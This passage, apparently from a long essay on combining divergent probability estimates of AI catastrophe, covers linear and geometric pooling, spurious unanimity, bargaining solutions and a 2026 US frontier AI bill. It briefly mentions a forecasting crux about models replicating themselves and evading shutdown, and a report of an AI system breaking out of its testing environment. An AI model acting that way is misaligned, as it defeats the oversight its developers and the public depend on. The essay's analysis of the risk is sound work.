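The forecasters in the 2023 debate argued and read together for eight weeks, so they shared most of their evidence, and geometric pooling suits them better than multiplying. A company with unpublished test results, or a government with classified ones, is closer to the case of private evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew point out that a group able to collect everything a formula needs to extract private evidence could more easily ask for the evidence itself. That seems right for AI policy, and it supports disclosure rules however the parties pool.

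### Exaggerated reports

All these calculations depend on the parties reporting their probabilities honestly. A party that knows how the group will use its number has a reason to distort it, and linear and geometric pooling are vulnerable to different kinds of exaggeration.

| Reported credences (concerned, sceptical) | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0.12% (honest) | 10.06% | 1.70% |
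| 99%, 0.12% | 49.6% | 25.6% |
| 20%, 0.0001% | 10.0% | 0.05% |
| 99%, 0.0001% | 49.5% | 0.99% |
| 20%, 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

Linear pooling in effect lets the concerned party decide, so neither party has a reason to exaggerate. Even if the sceptical party reports zero, the pool is still 10% and the precaution stays in place. With equal weights, any report above 4% from the concerned party is enough by itself to keep the precaution.

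Under geometric pooling, both parties can change the outcome by misreporting. The concerned party can raise the pooled probability just by reporting 26% instead of 20%, which nobody could identify as dishonest. The sceptical party can reverse that by slightly lowering its own figure. Even if the concerned party reports 99%, the sceptical party can bring the pooled probability below 2% by reporting 0.0004%. If each expects the other to do this, their reports will soon reveal little about what they believe.

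Mennen objects to geometric pooling partly because one unreliable person can move the result as far as they like. Geometric pooling averages odds, which can be arbitrarily extreme, whereas probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so one person in a large group can move a linear average only so far. A reader offered a lottery as a counterexample. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in a hundred million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The linear pool is about one in a hundred, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric pool is about one in 20 million.

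Another reader described a case with the same numbers but the opposite lesson. Ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say one in a hundred million. The tenth looks up the sequence, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here the group should listen to the tenth person. The group can't tell from the numbers alone which case it is in, so neither formula can be right in both.

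A report of exactly zero is a veto under geometric pooling, because zero times anything is zero. A report of 100% likewise forces the pooled probability to 100%, and if one party reports 0% and the other 100%, the formula is undefined. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, defend the veto for groups whose members started from the same beliefs and have since learned different facts. Suppose two detectives have three equally likely suspects, and one detective has cleared the first suspect while the other has cleared the second. Geometric pooling correctly leaves only the third. Linear pooling still assigns a 25% chance to each of the two cleared suspects.

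The defence holds only if the party reporting zero knows a fact that rules out the event. Nobody has observed anything that rules out an AI catastrophe, so a zero from the sceptical party would be a bluff or a mistake. The parties could forbid reports of 0% and 100%, but a report of 0.0001% would have almost the same effect as zero.

### Choosing the weights

Giving the parties equal weight is also a choice, and it matters far more under geometric pooling than under linear pooling. With linear pooling, the group adopts the precaution as long as the concerned party's weight is above about 9.5%, so the decision would be the same under nearly any weighting the parties might plausibly agree on. With geometric pooling, the concerned party needs a weight of just over 53%, so a small shift from equal weights in its favour would reverse the decision against the precaution. If there were more than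 two parties, all weighted equally, it would take ten sceptical parties for each concerned one to bring the linear pool below 2%.

Past accuracy would be the natural basis for unequal weights, but the scores from the 2022 tournament favour the domain experts only on AI progress. One might therefore give them more weight on questions about what AI will be able to do and equal weight on whether it will kill people. Dietrich and List explain that linear pooling doesn't allow this, because if the weights vary between events, the pooled probabilities may not add up as probabilities must. Equal weights are the obvious default, and American officials used them when they averaged climate models to set a carbon price.

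The choice of weights also depends on the aim. Equal weights make sense for a fair compromise, where each party's standing matters even if one is better informed, but the better-informed party should count for more if the aim is the most accurate probability. Dietrich and List think that linear pooling is defensible only as a fair procedure, and that a pool meant to reflect the evidence should be geometric or multiplicative. For two parties that have to sign the same law, fairness probably matters more. But a sceptical party is unlikely to consider a procedure fair if it lets the concerned party decide.

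### Reporting a range

A group could also pool its opinions into a set of probabilities instead of a single number, an option Elkin and Pettigrew discuss. In the running example, the set would contain every probability from 0.12% to 20%. Such a set combines the main advantages of the two averages. The range for an event depends only on the parties' credences in that event, and the result is the same whether they update before or after pooling. No rule that produces a single probability has both properties, unless it adopts one party's opinion.

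The decision is clear when the whole range falls on one side of the threshold. After the evidence with a likelihood ratio of 18, the range runs from 2.1% to 81.8%, so every probability in it supports the precaution and the parties would agree without pooling. Before that evidence, the range includes the 2% threshold, so the group needs another rule for deciding under a range of probabilities.

Extreme reports are a problem here too, because one member with an unsupported view can stretch the range to, say, 1% to 99%, which is useless as guidance. Elkin and Pettigrew know of no settled way to give such a member less weight without excluding them. They also consider a set that contains only the credences the members reported, here 0.12% and 20%. This set meets every condition on their list, largely because it leaves the disagreement unchanged.

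Still, it may be more honest to report a range than a single figure, because a reader who sees only a pooled figure of 10.06% can't tell that nobody involved believes it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) stresses that estimates of AI catastrophe have little empirical evidence behind them, and encourages policymakers to use other ways of expressing uncertainty as well as probabilities.

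### The record on forecasting questions

Where outcomes are known, one can test which rule predicts better. In theory, each rule is guaranteed to beat the forecasters' average score on its own measure of accuracy. For squared error, the linear pool's error equals the forecasters' average error minus the spread of their forecasts around the pool. In the running example, its error is 0.0099 lower than the parties' average whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other rule can guarantee as large an improvement. For the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes much more heavily, geometric pooling offers the largest guarantee, an improvement of 0.095 either way. Choosing between the rules on theoretical grounds therefore requires deciding how heavily to penalise a forecast of 0.12% for something that then happens.

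In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared the rules on about 1,300 people's forecasts for 69 geopolitical questions. Geometric pooling beat both linear pooling and the median, and *extremising* the result improved it further. Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability away from 50%. In an older experiment by David Seaver, eleven groups of four people answered 100 general-knowledge questions, and the two rules did about equally well. The individual probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, where the rules seldom differ by much.

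A larger test covers 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus. Half of the questions had at least 78 forecasters. Lower scores are better.

| Rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 0.138 | 0.438 |
| Geometric, equal weights | 0.130 | 0.409 |
| Linear, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Geometric, more weight on recent forecasts | 0.116 | 0.370 |

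Geometric pooling scores better on both measures, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improves the Brier score about twice as much as changing the formula does. Part of geometric pooling's advantage may also come from two biases of Metaculus forecasters, who used to be underconfident and tended to overestimate the chance that the events they were asked about would happen. Both biases favour a rule that gives lower probabilities to unlikely events.

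Extremising illustrates the risk of applying such lessons to AI. On the Metaculus questions, a power of 2.5 made the logarithmic score worse, while a power of 1.5 improved the results on more recent questions. In the running example, a power of 1.5 would cut the geometric pool from 1.70% to 0.23%. That would be reasonable if both parties were underconfident in the way the Metaculus crowd was, but there is no evidence that people who estimate the risk of AI catastrophe are.

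The tests also include few cases with such a large disagreement. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two rules typically differ by less than three percentage points. When one group says 20% and another says 0.12%, linear pooling gives about 10% and geometric pooling about 1.7%. Researchers would typically need 30 to 50 independent questions with that split to get 20-to-1 evidence about which figure is closer to how often such events happen. AI catastrophe is only one question, and the parties have to set their policy before anyone knows the answer.

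## The duel: when unanimous agreement rests on opposite beliefs

Linear pooling never overrides a unanimous preference, provided the parties value outcomes the same way. If they value outcomes differently, it is less clear that a group should follow every unanimous preference. The standard counterexample is the duel in Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004).

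Two men agree to fight a duel, although either could back down. One will win and the other will die. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure that he will win. A man who wins with probability q has an expected payoff of q − 5(1 − q), or 6q − 5, which is positive if q is above five sixths, about 83.3%. At 85%, each man expects to gain 0.1. Because both prefer to fight, the Pareto condition requires society to prefer the duel too.

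But the men can't both be right. If A has an 85% chance of winning, B has a 15% chance and should expect to lose 4.1. A wants to fight only if his chance is above 83.3%, and B only if A's chance is below 16.7%, so if they agreed on the probability, at least one of them would back down. Whoever wins, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 5, for a total loss of 4. An onlooker who cares equally about both men can therefore see that the duel does harm without knowing who is the better shot.

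This is *spurious unanimity*, agreement that exists only because differences in beliefs and differences in values cancel out. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives a gentler example. A poor country is deciding whether to build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. Others treasure it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but they disagree about whether it will end the old way of life and whether that would be good. Mongin concludes that a foreign donor can't justify paying for the bridge by citing this agreement.

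Gilboa and his co-authors do not argue that society should forbid the duel. A liberal society might let the men fight because the fight is their own business. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in a draft of *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, add the case of Mary, who loves coffee and picks the cup she thinks contains it. Nobody else minds which cup she takes, but everyone else is convinced that the one she picked contains tea. Society may leave the choice to Mary, but her preference is a poor reason for society to think she has picked the better cup.

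### Two states that both refuse a treaty

Suppose two states are racing to build the most powerful AI, and a treaty would stop the race. Each values winning the race at 1, the treaty at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85% sure of winning. Both refuse to sign. Their agreement doesn't show that the treaty is a bad idea because, like the agreement to duel, it rests on opposite beliefs about who will win. If the states agreed that each had an even chance, each would expect to lose 2 by racing and both would sign. They would also both sign if they agreed on any other probability between 16.7% and 83.3% that the first state would win.

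News about who is ahead is unlikely to help, because whatever lowers one state's confidence tends to raise the other's. Evidence that a lead does not last, for example because rivals can steal trained models, could lower both states' confidence, which would only have to fall from 85% to just under 83.3%.

We can't tell from the refusals alone whether the unanimity is spurious. If each state valued losing at only −0.5, it would race whenever it thought its chance of winning was above one third. Both would then race even if they agreed that each had a 50% chance of winning, and their unanimous refusal would be genuine. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, describes the general difficulty of separating what people believe from how much they care about each outcome using only their choices. Some economists respond by returning to the full Pareto condition. For a treaty, it seems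 better to ask the states for their credences and stakes, even though they may exaggerate.

The race is also worse than the duel in that it could harm people in countries that have no say in it, whereas the duellists risk only their own lives. The liberal case for leaving the parties alone is therefore weaker for the race.

### Why no group can follow every unanimous preference

Spurious unanimity underlies an impossibility result. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved one form of it in 1979, and Mongin proved another in 1995. Suppose that every party maximises expected value by its own beliefs and values, that the group does so by beliefs and values of its own, and that the group follows every unanimous preference. Then the group's preferences must be those of a single party, in effect a dictator. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, notes the two exceptions,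 when all parties have the same beliefs or all have the same values.

Bets on things that only one party cares about show why. One possible subject for a bet is the METR crux from the 2023 debate, a finding that leading models can replicate themselves and evade being switched off. The median pair put the chance of this at 31.5% (concerned) and 15% (sceptical). Suppose the concerned party wants a research institute, the sceptical party wants a port, and neither cares about the other's project.

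The group first chooses between funding the institute if METR reports the finding and funding it if a lottery with a 25% chance comes up. The concerned party prefers to rely on METR, since 31.5% is more than 25%, and the sceptical party doesn't mind. The group should therefore prefer METR too, so it must give the finding a probability above 25%. It then faces the same choice for the port. The sceptical party prefers the lottery, since 15% is less than 25%, and the concerned party doesn't mind. Now the group must give the finding a probability below 25%.

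No probability is both above and below 25%. The group can avoid the contradiction only by attaching no value to one party's project, which means ignoring what that party wants. It can do this only if it is allowed to be indifferent when one party has a preference and the other has none. Mongin's theorem has the same two versions. If the group must follow a preference only when every party holds it strictly, one party is a dictator, and if the group must also side with one party when the others are indifferent, no solution exists.

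The running example falls under one of the theorem's exceptions because its two parties value outcomes the same way, which real parties rarely do. The theorem applies as soon as each party has a project of its own, as legislators usually do.

### Restricting the Pareto condition

Mongin reports that most writers would keep expected value and drop the Pareto condition. Gilboa and colleagues instead keep a restricted version of the condition, which applies only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that all parties agree on. If every party is indifferent between two of these options, the group must be indifferent too. The restricted condition doesn't apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win.

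They prove that a group satisfies this restricted condition exactly when its values are a weighted sum of the parties' values and its beliefs are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to one. This is linear pooling of both, although the condition itself does not refer to averaging. Events that every party considers 50% likely show part of the reason. Each party is indifferent between receiving a prize if such an event happens and receiving the same prize if it doesn't. The group must then be indifferent too, so its probability must also be 50%. The proof extends this to all other events. With equal weights, the group gives each man a 50% chance of winning the duel and assigns a total value of −4 to either outcome, so it prefers no duel.

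The theorem leaves the weights open and allows negative ones. Brandl adds conditions under which the group averages the parties' beliefs with equal weight. The group also rescales each party's values so that the party's best outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0, then adds up the parties' values. A party could therefore gain hardly any influence by declaring a catastrophe to be a hundred times worse than everyone else thinks.

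The drawback of this repair is that the group no longer has to follow a unanimous preference wherever the parties disagree about probabilities, which covers most of AI policy. The group also has the same trouble with new evidence as under linear pooling. Dietrich shows this with a variant of the duel in which B is reckless and values death at 0 instead of −5. A and B are each initially 85% sure of winning, B largely because he might have a superior weapon. Both then learn that B doesn't have one. Each man still wants to fight, but the group's view depends on how it uses the news. The table shows the group's probability that A wins and the average value it expects from the duel.

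| Group's method | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| Average the men's updated beliefs linearly | 50%, −0.75 | 72%, −0.19 |
| Average linearly first, then update | 50%, −0.75 | 83%, +0.08 |
| Pool geometrically, in either order | about 50%, −0.74 | 80%, +0.01 |

With linear pooling, the group opposes the duel if the men update their beliefs before pooling them, and favours it if they pool first and the group then updates. Dietrich requires that the order make no difference. He also weakens the Pareto condition further, so that it applies only when the parties agree on every probability, and requires that small changes in the parties' preferences not make the group's preferences jump. Only one kind of rule meets these requirements, a weighted sum of values combined with geometric pooling of beliefs.

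His group responds consistently to evidence, but it is even less bound to follow its members. People who already agree about every probability have little need for a theory of how to combine beliefs. The theorem also does not hold when there are exactly two possible states of the world, as in the running example. The conditions then permit linear pooling as well, so the theorem can't determine whether the concerned and sceptical parties should act on 10.06% or 1.70%.

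Dietrich expects, though he does not prove, that his updating requirement and the stronger condition of Gilboa and his co-authors are incompatible unless one party dictates the group's beliefs. If he is right, a group has to choose between respecting more of its members' agreements and responding consistently to evidence.

### The no-betting test

Both repairs produce a complete ranking of policies for the group, but negotiators usually need only to know whether unanimous support for a proposed agreement counts in its favour. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose a test for this, here called the *no-betting test*. Every party must prefer the agreement given its own beliefs, and there must also be a single belief that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it.

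They compare two deals. In the first, Ann and Bill bet a dollar on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year. Ann thinks the chance is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so both like the bet, but if they agreed on the probability, they couldn't both expect to gain. In the second, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he puts up the million for half the profit. If both believed 30%, Barry would still expect to gain $0.8 million, and Agnes would still expect to gain without risking anything. Their deal, unlike the bet, doesn't depend on their disagreement.

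An equivalent version of the test does not involve searching for a belief. An agreement passes if, for every way of weighting the parties it affects, at least one possible outcome makes their weighted total higher than it would be without the agreement. The duel fails because equal weights give a total of −4 whoever wins. A regulator that knew how the parties valued the outcomes could check this without knowing what they believe.

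When the parties value outcomes the same way, any agreement they all prefer passes the test, because any one party's belief can serve as the shared belief. In the running example, the half-unit version of the precaution passes because it is a net gain at either party's credence. Problems arise when the parties' interests diverge, for instance because the deal includes payments from one to the other.

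Mongin's standard for genuine unanimity is stricter because it also requires the parties to share their reasons. Suppose the concerned party supports a rule on reporting AI incidents because the reports might reveal a loss of control, while the sceptical party supports it because they would expose fraud. If the parties value outcomes alike, each would still support the rule after adopting the other's beliefs. It would be odd to discount that agreement, and the no-betting test doesn't discount it.

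Gilboa and colleagues themselves point out a loophole in the test. The shared belief can be anything, including one that no party holds. In the race between two states, someone could add an outcome in which both win and share lasting abundance. Both states may consider this impossible, but if they believed it likely they would both want to race, so their refusal of the treaty would pass the test. Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong close the loophole in their own welfare criterion by considering only beliefs that lie between those of the parties, so an outcome that every party thinks impossible stays impossible.

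Gilboa and his co-authors resist this restriction because, once the parties disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, and then all of them might be. They also value a test that doesn't depend on knowing people's beliefs, which the parties could misreport. For AI policy, the stricter version still seems safer. Advocates of almost any plan can describe a future where it works out well for everybody, and the looser version would let them justify the plan with a future that nobody expects.

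### Agreement between parties with private information

An agreement can pass even the stricter test and still be a mistake. Parties may agree on a probability only because each knows something the others do not. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) explains that Mongin and Pivato identified this problem in 2020 and called it complementary ignorance.

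Suppose two companies guard the same AI model, and a catastrophe will happen if and only if both of their monitoring systems fail. Both companies know that each system has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the other. Each then discovers that its own system has failed and doesn't tell the other. Each now puts the probability of catastrophe at 1%, which is below the running example's threshold of 2%, so both reject the 10-unit precaution. They value outcomes alike and agree on the probability, so their agreement falls under the restricted Pareto condition and passes the no-betting test. But if they pooled what they know, they would be certain of the catastrophe.

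Linear pooling leaves the probability of catastrophe at 1%. Geometric pooling also gives 1% if the companies pool only their probabilities for "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Geometric pooling over all four combinations of working and failed systems gives 100%, because each company has ruled out the combinations in which its own system works. Dietrich's weaker Pareto condition also avoids the mistake, since it doesn't apply to companies that disagree about which system has failed.

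The simplest remedy is for the companies to talk. Exchanging only their probabilities would be enough here, because a company whose own system worked would have said 0%. Mongin makes the same point with people who draw balls from an urn and reverse their shared judgement once they hear one another's opinions, although he suspects harder cases could take many rounds of exchange.

Pivato and Tchouante treat how to weigh the parties' interests as an ethical question and how likely an event is as an epistemic one, and they see no reason for one theorem to answer both. They therefore apply a Pareto condition only to gambles on events to which people with very different beliefs give almost the same probability, such as whether a digit far along in a randomly chosen number is odd. Private information about AI hardly affects these probabilities. The condition makes the group's values a weighted sum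 of the parties' values but does not determine the group's beliefs, so the group can choose a way to combine beliefs that suits the evidence. This separation suits AI policy well, because deciding whose losses count takes a different kind of argument from estimating how probable catastrophe is. But the condition does not give negotiators a probability of catastrophe to act on, so they still have to settle the question on which they disagree most.

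### Parties who hold a range of probabilities

Many people would rather give a range for the risk of AI catastrophe than a single number. In the model most of this literature uses, a party that gives a range judges one policy at least as good as another only if the first does at least as well at every probability in that range. Vaguer beliefs might seem to leave more room for agreement.

Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that when each party holds a range of probabilities, a group can follow every unanimous preference and still give weight to all the parties' values only if at least one probability lies in everyone's range. The two sides of the 2023 debate would fail this condition if each took the spread of its members' final forecasts as its range, because those spreads did not overlap.

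Overlap is not enough if the parties consider some probabilities in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that the group must then ignore someone unless all parties share a most plausible probability. Suppose the concerned party allows anything from 1% to 40% but finds 20% most plausible, while the sceptical party allows anything up to 5% but finds 0.12% most plausible. Their ranges overlap between 1% and 5%, but the group must still ignore one of them. The same would be true if their most plausible values differed only slightly.

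Spurious unanimity can arise even between parties who hold exactly the same range of probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians, Ann and Bob, consider a reform. In one state of the world Ann gains 30 and Bob loses 70, and in the other Bob gains 30 and Ann loses 70. Keeping the status quo gives both of them 0. Both think the probability of the state that favours Ann lies somewhere between 20% and 80%. At 80% Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20% Bob does, so neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good. If the group has to respect their shared reluctance to judge, it can't conclude this either, even though Ann and Bob together lose 40 from the reform in both states.

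Kurata and Nakamura prove that a rule requiring groups to respect such shared reluctance generally makes one party a dictator over values, unless all members hold the same single probability. They fix this by applying the rule only where the parties agree about which outcomes are better. If the parties hold single credences of 20% and 0.12%, the group's range must then include at least one probability from 0.12% to 20%. Conflicting beliefs cause the problem. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) find that the same rule does not force a dictatorship on parties who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own values.

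### What a joint policy must show beyond the signatures

A treaty that two states sign for opposite reasons may still be legitimate. Mongin separates the Pareto condition from the democratic principle that people may bind themselves by what they jointly decide, and he does not think spurious agreement undermines that principle. But the states' agreement would not show that the treaty is good.

To show that, the treaty's supporters should be able to name a probability of catastrophe, between the parties' credences, at which every party would still gain. If the treaty also depends on other uncertain events, such as who will win a race, they need a shared belief about those too. The parties should settle the list of possible outcomes before anyone argues for a particular text, so that nobody can justify a bad deal by adding an improbable good outcome. They should also tell one another what they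 know, or at least their credences and the reasons for them. A company that will not disclose its safety tests can't reasonably cite everyone's agreement as evidence that its models are safe.

A practical reason to insist on a shared belief is that if an agreement fails the no-betting test, then in every possible outcome at least one party is no better off than it would have been without the agreement. That party will have no reason of its own to keep to it.

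## Bargaining solutions and the 2026 negotiation over a US frontier AI bill

Weakening the precaution in the running example isn't enough to make the sceptical party sign, because that party expects a net loss at any strength above zero. Suppose that at strength x, between 0 and 1, the precaution costs 10x units and removes a fraction x/2 of the risk. The concerned party then expects to gain 90x units and the sceptical party to lose 9.4x.

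A bargain becomes possible once the parties add a second issue. Suppose the concerned party can make a concession on an unrelated subject that costs it t units and is worth t units to the sceptical party, up to a limit of 20. If the fallback is no policy, the parties' gains from a deal are:

- concerned party: 90x − t
- sceptical party: t − 9.4x

At full strength, any concession between 9.4 and 20 units leaves both better off. Bargaining theory is an attempt to work out which of these deals they should choose.

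### The Nash solution

John Nash proposed four conditions for a reasonable bargain in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950):

1. No other possible deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
2. If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
3. The units in which each party measures its gains make no difference.
4. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change the deal.

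Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the fallback. In the running example, that deal is the full precaution with the full concession (x = 1, t = 20). The concerned party gains 70 units and the sceptical party gains 10.6, so the product is 742.

The gains are so unequal because the concession is limited. Without the limit, the concession would be 49.7 units and each party would gain 40.3. That is also the average gain under linear pooling, because bargaining would then lead to the same policy. If one party can compensate the other without limit, both can gain from the precaution whenever their expected gains add up to more than zero, which is also when an equal-weight linear pool recommends it. Under bargaining, however, the concerned party has to compensate the other.

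The Nash deal also passes the no-betting test, because any shared credence above 6% would leave both parties better off. At 6%, the precaution would be worth 20 units to each party, just enough to offset the concession. Only the linear pool (10.06%) exceeds this threshold, since the geometric pool is 1.70%.

### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Nash's fourth condition is the most disputed. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with monotonicity. Under this condition, if new options raise the most that one party can get at every level of gain the other might demand, and the other's best possible gain stays the same, the first party must not end up with less. Nash's rule can violate monotonicity.

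Their solution starts from the best deal each party could get with the other just willing to sign. The concerned party's best deal is the full precaution in return for a concession of 9.4 units, a gain of 80.6. The sceptical party's best deal is the full concession in return for a precaution of strength 0.22, a gain of 17.9. The solution is the efficient deal that gives both parties the same fraction of their best possible gain.

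| | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the precaution | 1 | 0.83 |
| Concession | 20 | 20 |
| Concerned party's gain | 70 (87% of its best) | 54.8 (68%) |
| Sceptical party's gain | 10.6 (59% of its best) | 12.2 (68%) |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky deal seems fairer to the sceptical party, but it depends on options that neither party expects to choose. If lawyers advise that nobody could enforce a precaution below half strength, the Nash deal stays the same, but the Kalai-Smorodinsky strength rises from 0.83 to 0.90 because the sceptical party's best possible deal is now worse. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, a negotiator who wants a stronger law can gain by getting weak versions ruled out early, even if nobody was going to propose them.

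### How the fallback changes the deal

Both solutions measure gains relative to the fallback, so a change in the fallback can affect the outcome more than the choice of solution does. Suppose the concerned party may soon be able to adopt the full precaution without the other's consent, perhaps after an election, and both parties agree on how likely that is.

| Probability that the concerned party can soon act alone | Nash deal | Kalai-Smorodinsky deal |
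|---|---|---|
| 0% | x = 1, t = 20 | x = 0.83, t = 20 |
| 50% | x = 1, t = 20 | x = 1, t = 17.1 |
| 80% | x = 1, t = 9.9 | x = 1, t = 9.9 |
| 100% | full precaution, no concession | full precaution, no concession |

In the last row, the parties cannot agree to remove the precaution, because the sceptical party would give at most 9.4 units to remove it and the concerned party would want at least 90. Each party's credence in catastrophe is the same in every row, so the terms of a deal are poor evidence of who had the better argument about the risk.

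### Bluffing about one's credence

Geometric pooling gives a concerned party a reason to exaggerate its credence, but in bargaining it has a reason to understate it, because a party that seems to need a deal more concedes more. If the concerned party claimed a credence of 5%, the Nash concession would fall from 20 units to 12.2, and its true gain would rise from 70 to 77.8. But if it claimed less than about 3.9%, its claimed gain would no longer cover the sceptical party's loss, and no deal would seem worth making.

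The sceptical party can gain little by understating its credence in catastrophe, which is already close to zero. Claiming a credence of exactly 0% would leave the Nash deal unchanged and lower the Kalai-Smorodinsky strength only from 0.83 to 0.81. The party would gain more by exaggerating how much it dislikes the precaution.

Public advocacy can therefore weaken a campaigner's position in private negotiation. A campaigner who publishes a 20% chance of catastrophe may persuade some voters, but also shows the other side how much the campaigner values its agreement.

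### Optimism and delay

The fallback table assumes that the parties agree about the election. Suppose instead that the concerned party is 95% sure it will soon be able to act alone, while the sceptical party puts the chance at 20%. The concerned party expects 85.5 units from waiting, so it will concede at most 4.5. The sceptical party expects to lose only 1.9 units by waiting, so it demands at least 7.5. No deal satisfies both, so they wait. If they agreed on any probability short of certainty, they could find terms that both prefer to waiting.

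The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003) that optimism alone is not enough to cause such a delay. In his model, two parties bargain over how to divide something. One of them is picked at random to make the offer in each round, and each overestimates how often it will be picked. Yildiz proved that if both know this optimism will last long enough, they agree at once. Whoever makes the next round's offer will have to concede a lot, because the other party will be optimistic about the rounds after that. The right to make that offer is therefore worth little, so expecting to have it gives a party little reason to wait.

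Parties delay agreement when they expect events to show who was right. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) models parties who disagree about their bargaining power and learn about it over time. Each expects experience to persuade the other, so patient parties may wait a very long time. An approaching election has the same effect. Yildiz's parties don't disagree about the danger of having no agreement, but a party worried about catastrophe has a similar reason to wait if it expects warning signs to persuade the sceptics. Unlike Yildiz's parties, it also has a reason to hurry, because it thinks a catastrophe may come before the sceptics are persuaded.

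### Agreements that shift influence as evidence arrives

A deal can also make use of the parties' different expectations. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch considers two people with different beliefs who jointly own a machine and must agree in advance on how it will act. He proves that if their agreement is efficient, the machine must give increasing weight to the interests of whoever predicted its observations better. Each owner's weight at any time is proportional to their starting weight multiplied by the probability they had assigned to everything observed so far.

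A warning sign might have a 90% chance of appearing if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance if it isn't. The concerned party puts the overall probability of seeing the sign at 22%, and the sceptical party puts it at 5.1%. If the parties start with equal weights and the sign appears, the concerned party's weight rises to about 81% and the sceptical party's falls to 19%. If it doesn't appear, the weights become about 45% for the concerned party and 55% for the sceptical party. Howard Raiffa's rule for reweighting a linear pool gives the same numbers, but here the weights apply to the parties' interests as well as their beliefs.

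Such shifts are efficient because each party gives up influence in a future it thinks unlikely. Suppose the parties have to decide who appoints the head of an AI agency. They could toss a coin, or they could let the concerned party choose if the warning sign appears and otherwise draw lots, with a 40% chance for the concerned party and 60% for the sceptical party. Under the second arrangement, the concerned party thinks it has a 53% chance of making the appointment and the sceptical party thinks it has a 57% chance, so both prefer it to the coin toss.

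This arrangement is a bet, however, and it fails the no-betting test. The concerned party prefers it only if the sign has more than a one-in-six chance of appearing, and the sceptical party only if the chance is lower than that. Critch's definition of efficiency therefore requires the kind of agreement that Gilboa and his co-authors distrust. The arrangement is also hard to enforce, because a legislature, unlike Critch's machine, can repeal its earlier commitments, and the party that lost influence will want to do so.

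### What Obernolte and Trahan traded

In 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives negotiated a trade with roughly this structure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wanted federal law to override state AI laws (preemption), and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted more oversight of AI companies. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Obernolte accepted substantial federal duties for AI companies, and Trahan accepted a broad override. Obernolte had backed a 2025 proposal to override state AI laws and put almost nothing in their place, and had then spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support an override. Trahan wrote that she agreed because of the April announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities.

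On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to invite comments before any bill was formally introduced, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the draft's main safety provisions. Large developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models would have to publish and follow plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body that tests AI models, would run the system, and its authorised funding would rise from $15 million to $100 million a year.

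In return, the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. These included the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, whose main requirements the draft would have made federal. States could still have regulated how people use AI after a company releases it.

### What the sponsors said about the risk

When Obernolte and Trahan introduced the revised bill in July, Obernolte said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States ahead in AI. Trahan said it would protect the public from catastrophic risks "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). These public statements don't support casting Trahan as the concerned party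 and Obernolte as the sceptical one.

The other four sponsors' statements don't divide neatly by party either. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, spoke of "a four-alarm fire". Erin Houchin, a Republican, pointed out that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Scott Franklin, also a Republican, stressed that the bill would spare startups. None of the six sponsors gave a probability of catastrophe.

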